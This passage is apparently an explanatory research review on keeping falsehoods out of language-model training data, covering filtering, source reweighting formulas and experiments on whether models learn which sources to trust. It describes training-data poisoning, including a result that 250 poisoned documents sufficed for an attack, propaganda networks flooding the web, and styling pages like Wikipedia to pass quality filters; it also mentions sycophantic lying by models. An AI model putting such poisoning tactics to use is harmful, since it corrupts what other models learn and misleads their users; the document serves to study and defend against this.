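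The model trained with 10% toxic text from 4chan was more toxic at first, scoring 49.5 on one toxicity test, compared with 41.4 for the clean model. The researchers then steered both models by shifting their internal activity away from patterns associated with toxicity. With strong steering, the score fell to 2.6 for the 4chan model and 19.8 for the clean one. Beyond 10% toxic text, the benefit started to shrink. Li and colleagues argue that more toxic examples give a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxicity easier to suppress without disturbing other abilities. However, strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model.

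It is unclear whether this applies to lies. Toxic language is often recognisable from its wording, but a lie can read exactly like the truth. Li and colleagues tested only toxicity and left other features for future work. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that bad examples may help a model control a general tendency, such as abusiveness, but that it can learn a precise fact only from the few documents that contain it. If so, filtering should stop a model from learning about an invented massacre, but might not make it less likely to invent things.

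Experiments with tiny models have given mixed results. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on pairs of facts. Its internal activity came to separate true statements from false ones even when every training statement was true. But when the researchers also trained which earlier words the model attended to, it ignored the first fact in each pair and could no longer handle false statements, because training had never required it to check one fact before predicting another.

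Exposure to false text doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Commercial models have presumably been trained on plenty of it. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave several of them one established source, such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, and one unreliable source, and told them to ignore the unreliable one. The unreliable source still influenced between 57% and 87% of the summaries from GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

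Even if a filter removed all 50 bad sources from the example corpus, 19,000 false claims would remain in the training data. A trainer can also show a model bad text without teaching it to imitate that text. In their safety experiments, Tan and colleagues kept unsafe passages as prompts but rewarded safe continuations. The average safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1, while ordinary training on the filtered SlimPajama text left it at 77.0. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) similarly argues for keeping misinformation in training, labeled as false.

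### Style, politics and honest minorities

Quality classifiers are a poor way to find dishonest sources because they respond to style. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3. They used it to score about 9,900 articles from news sites with a good record for accuracy and 7,700 from sites with a poor one, and found no significant difference in the scores. The filter's examples of good writing were Wikipedia, books and popular web pages, and an unreliable news site can easily imitate their tone.

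More recent filters have the same weakness. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their content. Depending on the filter, 5% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. A propagandist could do the same, and the Social Design Agency's plans already included Wikipedia-style sites. This is a good reason to judge sources by their record of false claims instead of their prose.

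Ratings based on accuracy can still be politically biased. Gururangan and colleagues cite evidence that readers are more likely to trust news that matches their own politics, and the people who rate sites may do the same. A trainer can test for this by checking random claims from sites with the same rating but different politics. If 30% of the claims on low-rated left-wing sites are false, but only 10% on low-rated right-wing ones, the ratings are harsher on the right and the trainer should correct for that. If the two rates match, filtering by the ratings may still remove more sites from one side because more of its sites are inaccurate. The checkers have political views too, so this test works best on claims with a clear factual answer.

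Filters can also remove honest text by people who write differently from the majority. Gururangan and colleagues applied the GPT-3 filter to American school newspapers and found that it favoured larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was modest, but together they produced large differences between the most and least favoured areas.

A low average error rate can hide this kind of harm. In the example corpus, the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the 950 good sources. Suppose 50 of those sources serve a small community with its own dialect, and the classifier flags 40% of them but only 3% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 5%, but the community has lost 40% of its text. A trainer can detect this by measuring errors separately for each group, and would restore most of the flagged sources by checking their claims.

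Honest sources with unpopular views need the same protection, particularly if the filter scores sources by how much they agree with other sources. Removing a local website that correctly denies a widely copied story would take away some of the only text from which the model could learn the truth.

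## Giving dishonest sources less weight

A filter either keeps a doubtful source or drops it, whereas reweighting allows anything in between. Ordinary training minimises the model's average loss, which is its penalty for predicting the text badly. With reweighting, the trainer minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_s w_s\, p_s\, L_s(\theta)$$

Here *p* is source *s*'s share of the text, *L*ₛ(*θ*) is the model's average loss on that source, and *w* is the weight the trainer gives it. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary training. A weight of 0 removes the source, which is why *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) calls data selection a hard version of reweighting.

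Reweighting can also give trusted sources more weight by repeating them. A passage used four times in training has a weight of 4. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes sampling Wikipedia more often as a common rule of thumb. It also describes a method that caps the number of repeats, since a model can overfit a small source that is repeated too often.

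### Sampling less or learning less

Suppose each training step uses 1,000 passages, 50 of them from bad sources, and the trainer wants those sources to count a quarter as much. The trainer can sample them less often, so that about 12 of their passages appear in each step, or keep all 50 and multiply each one's contribution to the update by 0.25. The bad sources' average effect on the model is about the same either way.

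Sampling bad sources less often takes less computing power than shrinking their contributions. But if training passes over the corpus only once, about three-quarters of the bad sources' pages never reach the model, including any true claims that appear nowhere else. Shrinking the contributions keeps every page in training. It also halves the random variation in the bad sources' total influence, because that influence comes from 50 passages instead of 12.

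Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, tested loss weights separately from sampling. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics. Doubling the relative weight of the mathematics loss on the same text raised scores from 27.67 to 38.59 on a school mathematics test and from 31.40 to 32.27 on a general knowledge exam. Li and colleagues did not measure truthfulness, and they note that their two forms of reweighting correspond exactly only under the simplest training algorithm. With the algorithms that developers use in practice, a weight of 0.25 may not cut a source's influence to exactly a quarter.

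### The example corpus again

In the example corpus, 20,000 of the bad sources' 50,000 claims are false, as are 19,000 of the other 950,000. If the bad sources have a weight of 0.25, the effective false rate is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 20{,}000 + 19{,}000}{0.25 \times 50{,}000 + 950{,}000} = \frac{24{,}000}{962{,}500} \approx 2.5\%$$

The last column of the table uses the imperfect classifier from the filtering example.

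| Weight on flagged sources | False rate if the flags are perfect | False rate with the imperfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 0.25 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 0 (removal) | 2.0% | 2.4% |

With perfect flags, giving flagged sources a weight of 0.25 achieves about three-quarters of the improvement that removing them would, and the bad sources' 30,000 true claims still have some influence. With the imperfect classifier, the same weight leaves the false rate 0.4 points higher than removal would, but an honest site flagged by mistake still has some influence.

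The trainer could also reach 2.5% by adding about 564,000 new true claims. That would lower the share of false text but not the amount, because all 39,000 false claims would still count in full. Giving dishonest sources less weight instead reduces those claims to the equivalent of 24,000.

This difference matters mainly when the training data has no true statements on the same question as the falsehood, as in the gibberish experiments, where 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work and 100 were not. At a weight of 0.25, the 250 would count as about 63, which might be too few, but it is untested whether a document at a quarter of the weight does a quarter of the harm. An attacker could also respond by publishing 1,000 documents.

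### Weights from a source's accuracy

If the trainer has estimated how often each source is right, there is a standard formula for turning that into a weight. Suppose several sources independently assert or deny a claim that is equally likely to be true or false, and source *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ. If the claim is true, the probability of the answers they gave is the product of *p*ᵢ for each source that asserts it and 1 − *p*ᵢ for each source that denies it. If the claim is false, the two swap places. Dividing the first product by the second and taking logarithms gives

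$$\ln\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} = \sum_{\text{assert}} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} - \sum_{\text{deny}} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Each source's vote therefore has a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the log-odds that the source is right, where *p* is the probability that it is right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that no other voting rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions.

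In the example corpus, good sources are right 98% of the time and get a weight of 3.89. Bad sources are right 60% of the time and get 0.41, about a tenth as much. These weights would put the effective false rate at 2.2%. A source that is right half the time gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative weight. Negative weights make sense in a vote, where a claim from a source that is usually wrong is evidence for the opposite. In training, a negative weight would push the model away from everything in the source's text, including its grammar, so 0 is a safer minimum.

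Small audits can produce infinite weights, because a source with no errors in its sample has an estimated accuracy of 100%. A source that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of showing no errors in a sample of 50 claims. One remedy is to add an imaginary true claim and an imaginary false one to every sample, which makes the weight for an error-free sample of 50 ln 51, or 3.93. For very small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a simpler weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. It can't become infinite, but it barely distinguishes a source that is right 98% of the time (0.48) from one that is right 90% of the time (0.40).

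The log-odds weight is the best choice for a vote, but not necessarily for training. Suppose five sources that are each right 90% of the time assert a claim, and a sixth, equally accurate, denies it. The vote makes the claim more than 99.9% likely to be true. A model that reproduced the weighted frequencies would give it only 83%, because it would match the share of sources that agree instead of combining their evidence. I would treat log-odds weights as a starting point to test.

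### Methods that choose weights automatically

Most research on weighting pretraining text aims at better prediction. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, developed an influential early method. It divides the text into domains, such as Wikipedia, books and web pages, and trains a small reference model on the original mixture. It then trains a second small model while adjusting the domain shares *α*, according to

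$$\min_\theta \max_\alpha \sum_i \alpha_i \left[L_i(\theta) - L_i^{\text{ref}}\right]$$

The term in brackets is the excess loss, or how much worse the second model predicts domain *i* than the reference model does. Domains with a high excess loss gain weight, so training concentrates on text the model can learn but hasn't yet. The average weights over this run then set the mixture of domains used to train the full-sized model.

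On a collection of 22 domains, the method raised the share of general web pages from 11.2% to 60.6%. It cut Wikipedia from 9.2% to 7.0% and PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, from 10.7% to 0.5%. A trainer looking for reliable sources would be unlikely to choose these changes. Even so, the average accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters rose by 6.5 percentage points on five language tests, most of them question answering. The formula does not penalise falsehood, and a model can learn a consistent false story as easily as a true one.

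Later methods choose weights differently but mostly keep the same kind of goal. Chen and colleagues' review includes DoGE, which favours domains whose training updates also help on a target domain, and RegMix, which predicts the best mixture from many small training runs. *DoReMi*'s weights can swing widely during training, which *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) attributes to noisy loss signals. *LinMix* (2026) works with up to 288 domains, but each is a combination of topic and format, so an honest health site and a dishonest one could fall into the same domain.

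Some of these rules might favour propaganda. The automatic method in *Beyond Data Schedule* makes each domain's weight proportional to one over the square root of its loss. Text that repeats the same stories is easy to predict, so a network of copied articles treated as its own domain could have half the loss of ordinary news, which would give it about 1.4 times the weight. *DataFlex* (2026) describes another approach that gives more weight to examples with a higher loss. That would favour a page correcting a common myth, but also a page of nonsense.

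When Tan and colleagues rewarded a model's continuations for general quality during pretraining, its average factuality score was 43.6, compared with 57.6 when they rewarded accuracy. They weren't reweighting sources, but the result is a reason to doubt that optimising for quality will also make a model truthful.

A trainer could aim at truth by choosing weights that improve performance on a small trusted set of carefully checked examples. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, built a general method for choosing weights this way. It calculates how a slight change in each training example's weight would affect the finished model's loss on the trusted set, then adjusts the weights accordingly. The researchers trained reward models on about 155,000 human comparisons of answers, with a trusted set of 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics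 and coding. On separate comparisons from the same fields, the loss was 15% lower than with equal weights. This loss measures how well the model predicts preferences, and the researchers report no test of truthfulness. The method would also inherit any errors or gaps in the trusted set.

### Experiments that measured truth

Nobody appears to have published the obvious experiment, which is to train two copies of a model, one with less weight on unreliable websites, and compare how truthful they are. The nearest experiments weight answers or annotators instead of websites.

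*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) puts extra weight on factual differences. It modifies direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one by a wider margin. When the better answer is factual and the worse one isn't, the modified method subtracts a fixed amount from the margin, so the model has to favour the factual answer more strongly to achieve the same loss. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%, and Qwen2.5-14B's score on one version of TruthfulQA rose from 50.0% to 58.5%. The method also reverses pairs in which the original label favoured a false answer over a factual one, and the gains may be due as much to those corrections as to the weighting. The weights depend on each answer's accuracy, regardless of who wrote it.

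Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, did weight by source, though their sources were annotators who chose among *K* possible answers. The method assumes that annotator *i* gives the model's answer with probability *β*ᵢ and otherwise guesses at random:

$$P(y) = \beta_i P_\theta(y) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

Training estimates *β* along with the model's own weights, without any correct answers to check against. Differentiating the logarithm of this formula shows how much each label counts, compared with ordinary training:

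$$\frac{\beta_i P_\theta(y)}{\beta_i P_\theta(y) + (1-\beta_i)/K}$$

When there are four options and the model assigns a label a 50% probability, an annotator with *β* = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.95 and one with *β* = 0.1 gets 0.18. If the model assigns the label only 5%, the weights fall to 0.64 and 0.02. Because the method discounts labels with a low probability under the model, it could give too little weight to an honest annotator who contradicts a widespread myth.

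On five question-answering tests with simulated annotators, the method beat ordinary finetuning in 152 of 162 set-ups, by 5.0 percentage points on average. On three datasets with real annotators of mixed quality, it beat the best alternative by 2.9 points on average. The alternatives included Dawid and Skene's method where it applied. The scores measure correct answers, which is close to measuring truthfulness. However, the largest model had only 780 million parameters. Some simulated annotators made systematic errors, but each had a different pattern, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a group repeats the same lie.

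Adding text has also raised truthfulness scores. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that adding machine-rewritten pages to filtered web text raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on one version of TruthfulQA from 36.1% to 40.6%. The added pages had passed a quality filter that doesn't check whether they are true. Source reliability has had less effect when a model considers it only while answering. In a small test in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model's TruthfulQA score rose from 85.03 to 85.19 when it was asked to assess how trustworthy its retrieved documents were before revising its answers.

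### Where a single weight fails

Lower weights do little for a topic that only bad sources cover. If the *n* false passages have weight *w* and the *m* true ones have weight 1, the frequency formula for the false answer becomes

$$P(\text{false}) = \frac{wn}{wn + m}$$

With 250 false passages and 50 true ones, giving the false passages a weight of 0.25 lowers their share of the total weight from 83% to 56%, so the false answer is still more likely. With no true passages, their share stays at 100% for any weight above 0, although a very low weight may stop the model from learning the claim.

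Giving low-rated sources less weight can also keep a model from learning true claims. In the experiments in *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), models rarely learned facts that they had seen eight times or fewer. If a fact appears 20 times, always on low-rated sites, a weight of 0.25 makes those appearances count as about five, so the model might never learn it.

A single weight also works badly for a source that is reliable on one subject but not on another. Suppose a site makes 800 claims about football, 1% of them false, and 200 about vaccines, 60% of them false. Overall, 12.8% of its claims are false, which gives a log-odds weight of 1.92, about half that of a good source. The football pages should get more weight than this and the vaccine pages none. Ghiasvand and colleagues handle this by estimating a separate reliability for each annotator on each task. A trainer could do the same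 for sites and topics, but auditing ten topics per site at 50 claims each would raise the number of checks from 50,000 to 500,000.

Coordinated sources are harder to handle because the log-odds formula assumes that sources err independently. Berend and Kontorovich call this the formula's only truly restrictive assumption. Ten independent sites that are each right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 4.05, enough to outvote one source that is right 98% of the time. If nine of them copy the tenth, the group should have a weight of only 0.41.

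If a trainer gave the Pravda network a weight of 0.25, its 3.6 million articles from 2024 would still count as 900,000. To make a story that appears on all 150 sites count as one low-rated article, the trainer would have to divide the 0.25 among the copies, giving each a weight of about 0.0017. This requires knowing that the sites belong together. If the trainer mistook independent confirmations of an event by honest newspapers for copies, the same correction would discount some of the best evidence in the corpus.

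## Whether models learn by themselves which sources to trust

Filtering and reweighting both require the trainer to know which sources are unreliable. A model might partly learn this from ordinary training if dishonest sources write in recognisable ways or often contradict the rest of the corpus. It could then learn to tell them apart from honest sources and absorb less of what they claim. Small experiments have produced both effects, but tests with larger models and real news sites have been much less encouraging.

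### Why predicting text could reward it

A model that only predicts text gains from detecting falsehoods if they come in clusters. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most pages to also claim that the Earth is flat. A model that detects that the hoax claim is false can therefore raise the probability of another falsehood and predict the rest of the page better.

Ravfogel and colleagues calculated the gain for an idealised corpus. Each text states two facts, which are both correct in a share *t* of the texts and both random in the rest. If there are very many possible wrong answers, a model that can tell which kind of text it has lowers its average penalty on the second fact by

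$$-t \ln t - (1-t)\ln(1-t)$$

This is 0.69 when half the texts are false and 0.056 when 1% are. Even 1% was enough to produce the effect in the experiments, though it appeared late. A small model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training text, but its internal activity began to separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500.

A skew across sources strengthens this incentive. In the example corpus of 1,000 sources, 3.9% of all claims are false. Once a source has made one false claim, the chance that its next claim is also false is

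$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.4^2 + 0.95 \times 0.02^2}{0.039} \approx 21\%$$

If every source had the same false rate, the chance would stay at 3.9% and the model would gain nothing by keeping track.

There is little evidence on how strongly falsehoods cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had judged whether each event mentioned was real. Two events from the same article were both judged certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. But an accurate article can mention an event to deny it, so these labels don't identify lies.

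The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text. It gave the correct ending of a factual sentence about 4.6 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. The model may have treated the whole passage as unreliable, or just continued a pattern of wrong answers. When the researchers shifted its internal activity towards the average for true statements, the correct answer generally became more probable, even after false sentences.

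### The persona hypothesis

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn to group sources. The BBC and the New York Times, for instance, share a formal style and agree on many facts. They call what such a group has in common a persona. If a prompt resembles text from a group of truthful sources, the model continues it as a member of that group would, even on a subject where it has seen little from any one member.

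They first tested whether a model adopts a persona before it answers. They asked Alpaca, a chat model, questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and graded its answers as truthful or not. They then trained a probe to predict the grade from the model's internal activity while it processed the question, before it answered. The probe's F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, was about 65%, better than guessing but far from reliable.

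The probe might have learned only which topics Alpaca is bad at. Joshi and colleagues checked the six largest topics separately, and the probe beat guessing on all but one. The probe could also have picked up the style of a question or a false assumption in it, which would fit the hypothesis without requiring any grasp of truth.

In their second test, they finetuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164, which concerned unrelated facts. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, for example, gives a model no information about whether one cold day disproves climate change. They also finetuned one copy on false answers and, as controls, two more on ordinary question-and-answer collections. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers.

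| Finetuning text | TruthfulQA, automatic grader | TruthfulQA, human graders | Other misconceptions, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA (control) | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO (control) | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The controls rule out the idea that just any practice at answering questions would have helped. Joshi and colleagues also found that finetuning on a quarter as much text worked just as well, which suggests that the training brought out something the model had already learned.

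The last column covers 83 questions from a different test, where training on true answers gained only 5.2 points, well within the margin of error of about 10 points. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, and some of the gain on TruthfulQA may come from learning to say no. Training on false answers clearly lowered scores on both tests. It may be easier to teach a model to repeat misconceptions in general than to avoid them in general.

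### Sources that are truthful across topics

To find out where a truthful persona might come from, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic. Each line named a source and gave an equation, such as "A | 3 op 2 = 5". Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, if the true meaning of "op" was addition, the false one might be subtraction, which would give 1 instead of 5. Truthful sources used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful ones at most 20%.

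In one version, sources A and B were truthful on all four operators and C was untruthful on all four. The model also saw four sources, D to G, but never with the fourth operator. When the researchers tested the model on these sources with the fourth operator, it tended to give the true answer for G, which had been truthful on the other three, and the false answer for D, which had been untruthful on them.

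In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful on only two operators, with little overlap. The model still saw the true meaning of every operator, but no group of sources was consistently truthful. Its answers for the missing combinations followed no clear pattern, and it tended to answer falsely even for G.

Probes on the version with a truthful group recovered the true answer from the model's internal activity in 92–100% of cases and the false one in 79–96%, whichever source the line named. Both rates were far higher than for the answer to an unrelated operation. The model apparently worked out both answers and then chose between them according to the source. That would explain why a little finetuning can change so many answers at once, since it only has to change which answer the model chooses.

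Joshi and colleagues list several ways in which real text is harder than their training data. Their model received the name of the source on every line, while a model trained on real text often has to infer the source from the writing. In their data, true and false answers were equally easy to compute, and truthful sources agreed on nearly everything, which real ones don't. Their experiments show that some features separate truthful from untruthful text, but these could be superficial, such as formality, which a careful liar can copy.

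The arithmetic sources were also far more extreme than most websites. Each untruthful source was wrong at least 80% of the time on every subject, while the bad sources in the example corpus are wrong 40% of the time. A site that is accurate about football and wrong about vaccines looks more like the sources in the version that failed.

More recent work suggests that models don't have a single, general representation of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found some internal patterns that mark truth across many subjects and others that do so in only one. Their probes carried over well between most kinds of truth but failed on sycophantic lying, or telling users what they want to hear. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that giving a model a persona with a historically different worldview only partly shifts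 its representation of truth. A model can therefore write in the voice of an unreliable source without fully representing the source's claims as true.

### Random tags as sources

A model could recognise a hoax site and still absorb its stories. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's track record changes how much a model internalises from it. They say a model internalises a statement if it treats the statement as true when answering related questions. For example, a model that had internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would tell someone who wanted to see the tower to go to Rome.

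The researchers used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced many of the names with meaningless aliases, so a training example might ask what "xyz" did and give the answer "queen". Separate texts defined the aliases, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first word is a tag, a random string that stands for a source.

In the first stage of finetuning, definitions with one tag always matched the questions and answers, and definitions with another tag never did. For instance, if a text with the unreliable tag defined "abc" as Socrates, the answers about "abc" might place this person in Britain. The model could learn which tag was reliable only by comparing definitions with answers that appeared in other texts.

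The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. It included no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those defined with the reliable tag, although all the new definitions matched the answers counted as correct. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repeats.

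Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. The model predicted the words of both kinds of definition equally well, so it could reproduce a statement from the unreliable source without using it to answer questions. A trainer who looked only at prediction scores would have missed the effect.

### What strengthens and weakens the effect

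The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size, partly because the task requires background knowledge, such as the fact that Socrates did not live in Britain. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B and two other families of language model, with questions about books and films, and in a small image classifier. A tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles showed it weakly, so pretraining on ordinary text isn't essential.

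The effect was weaker with larger batches, which average more examples into each update of the weights. It essentially disappeared when each update used the whole dataset, but the model also answered worse overall, so the batch size may not have been the direct cause. On direct questions about who an alias was, the effect also depended on word order, appearing only when the person's name came last in the definition.

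The researchers also varied how often each tag correctly indicated whether a definition was true or false. At 50%, the tags carried no information and made no difference. As they became more predictive, the gap between their effects widened. At 95%, the model absorbed false definitions with the mostly reliable tag more than true definitions with the mostly unreliable one, even though the training questions contradicted those false definitions.

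The researchers also gave some of the new definitions in the second stage a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked directly who an alias referred to, the model did better on aliases with this new tag than on those with the reliable one, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that it had learned to trust the reliable tag. They could not explain this result, and the reliable tag did better when they combined both stages into one. If real models behave the same way, a dishonest publisher could escape a bad reputation by moving to a new web address.

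### Why a tag might change learning

The model may have learned to read the reliable tag as "is" and the unreliable one as "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider this a useful but incomplete explanation, because nothing in training required the model to apply those meanings to new aliases.

They found better support for an explanation based on the direction of training updates. Each text changes the model's weights in some direction, its gradient. If the gradient of a definition, *g*ᵈ, points the same way as the gradient of a question about the same alias, *g*ᑫ, then learning the definition also improves the answer. The usual measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between them:

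$$\cos(g_d, g_q) = \frac{g_d \cdot g_q}{\lVert g_d \rVert\,\lVert g_q \rVert}$$

After the first stage had begun, the gradients lined up more closely for new definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable tag, even before the model had trained on any of them. It is still unclear what makes them line up.

In the main experiment, a probe of the model's internal activity could not identify which tag had introduced an alias. This suggests that the tag mattered when the model learned the definition, and that the model did not store both kinds of definition and ignore the unreliable ones when it answered. If so, a model that learns late in training that a source is dishonest may have no way to discount what it has already learned from that source.

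The experiments measured whether a source agreed with the rest of the training text, not whether it was accurate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could look reliable if enough other text supports them. A network of sites that repeats the same falsehood could provide that support itself.

### Two newspapers

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested how accurate a source has to be before a model follows it. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included a description that named no outlet and matched either TechNews's or BusinessNews's. TechNews's reliability was the share of these 40 descriptions that matched its own.

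After finetuning GPT-3, the researchers asked it about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had only the two conflicting reports.

| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

When an outlet had been right 75% of the time, the model followed it on 92% of new questions rather than 75%. Always following the more reliable outlet is the best policy when there are only two conflicting reports to go on, but it also lets a source be wrong fairly often and keep nearly all its influence. When TechNews had been wrong about one chatbot in ten, the model still gave its version every time.

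The test was easy in some respects, because each description named its outlet and the model only had to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked models to behave as the more reliable outlet had described, the early results were inconclusive.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) proposes that in both the newspaper and tag experiments, the model infers a source's reliability as the best explanation of its training text. *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, restates the tag result across several kinds of model. David Krueger, an author of the tag paper, co-supervised the thesis, so it isn't an independent replication. Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with a natural web corpus.

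### Larger models and ordinary credibility

The closest larger test found that a claim's apparent source had almost no effect. *Believe It or Not* finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on documents that presented an invented claim as true, and varied who appeared to be making it. One version cited well-known people and institutions, another cited plausible fictional ones, and a third removed every affiliation. The model absorbed the claim about equally in all three cases. It absorbed the claim somewhat less on some tests when everyday wording replaced technical language. The most important factors were that the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another.

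This doesn't contradict the tag experiments outright, because none of the versions attributed the claim to a source with a record of lying, and no competing source denied it. But the model could have learned during pretraining that famous institutions are more reliable than unknown ones, and any such lesson made no measurable difference to what it absorbed. This gives trainers some reason to doubt that pretraining will teach a model to trust some websites more than others.

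In some conditions, models can identify useful text without help. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, mixed one part useful biographical text with seven parts junk, which cut the amount of useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20. When they put the same marker at the start of every useful text, the reduction was only a factor of 2, although they never told the model what the marker meant. But usefulness in this experiment depended on how often facts recurred, not on whether they were true, so a source that repeated one false story thousands of times would also count as useful.

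### Using what a model knows about sources

If a model learned in pretraining which sources to trust, one might expect it to use that knowledge when a prompt names a source. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this on 13 models, the newest being GPT-5. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a certain news site gave a particular figure, and asked again. They randomly assigned the figures to 132 real news sites, which varied in reliability and popularity. Some figures were correct, and others were between a third and three times the true value.

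If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the model's answers before and after, and *R* is the site's reliability according to human ratings, the score is the rank correlation

$$\text{source discernment} = \operatorname{corr}\left(|P_1 - P_2|,\ R\right)$$

A score of 1 would mean that more reliable sites always moved the answer further, and 0 would mean that reliability made no difference. The 13 models scored between 0.02 and 0.06. Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, but its influence was also small. Larger and newer models were better at rejecting figures that were far from the truth, but no better at distinguishing between sites.

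Ignorance about the sites explains only part of this. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to rate each site before answering again, the models' ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.41. The score rose only to 0.09, partly because the models' ratings were often wrong. The amount the models changed their answers correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, so they acted on those ratings somewhat, but far from fully. *The SMeL Test* also reports that every model it tested could say which sources were better, but none acted on this consistently. Models that reason step by step before answering did better.

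Models are more discerning when they can compare two sources. *The SMeL Test* gave models one untrustworthy document, such as a piece of fan fiction, among irrelevant pages, and told them to say they didn't know unless they had reliable information. Every model repeated the document's claim more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always. They were far better at picking the right answer when a trustworthy document contradicted the bad one. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) also found that models clearly preferred the more credible source when two conflicted, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference.

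This is the opposite of what would help with data voids, where a dishonest source is often the only one on its subject. Similar writing styles also make the task harder. Models made more mistakes on pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from a site with a poor record, than on invented documents in very different styles.

Models may follow an unreliable source even when explicitly told how inaccurate it is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models on multiple-choice questions after showing them another predictor's choice and its supposed accuracy. Both models shifted towards that choice even when the stated accuracy was 0%, which should have ruled that choice out.

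These tests measure how a model treats a source in its prompt. The tag experiments suggest that a source's record can affect what a model learns in training even if the model can't use that record later. A model could therefore fail the prompt tests and still have learned less from unreliable sites, but nobody has shown that this happens with real sites.

### What a skew makes easier

A few consistently bad sources should be much easier to recognise than many people who lie now and then. Consider an ideal reader who can check some of a source's claims against other text. In the example corpus, 5% of sources are bad, with 40% of their claims false, compared with 2% for good sources. A false claim is 20 times as likely from a bad source, and a true one is 0.61 times as likely. If two of the first five claims are false, the odds that the source is bad become

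$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 20^2 \times 0.61^3 \approx 4.8$$

which is a probability of about 83%.

If the bad sources are false only 5% of the time, even 50 checked claims, three of them false, raise the odds that a source is bad by a factor of only 3.6, which moves the probability from 5% to about 16%. Most people in the lying surveys resemble these occasional liars more than the prolific ones. Judging sources would not catch their falsehoods, so a model could reject them only by judging each claim on its content.

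The calculation also assumes that the reader can tell which claims are false. A model has to learn that from the same corpus, so it needs enough honest text on the subjects where the source lies. A source that lies only where nobody contradicts it will look completely reliable.

### The source that earns trust before it lies

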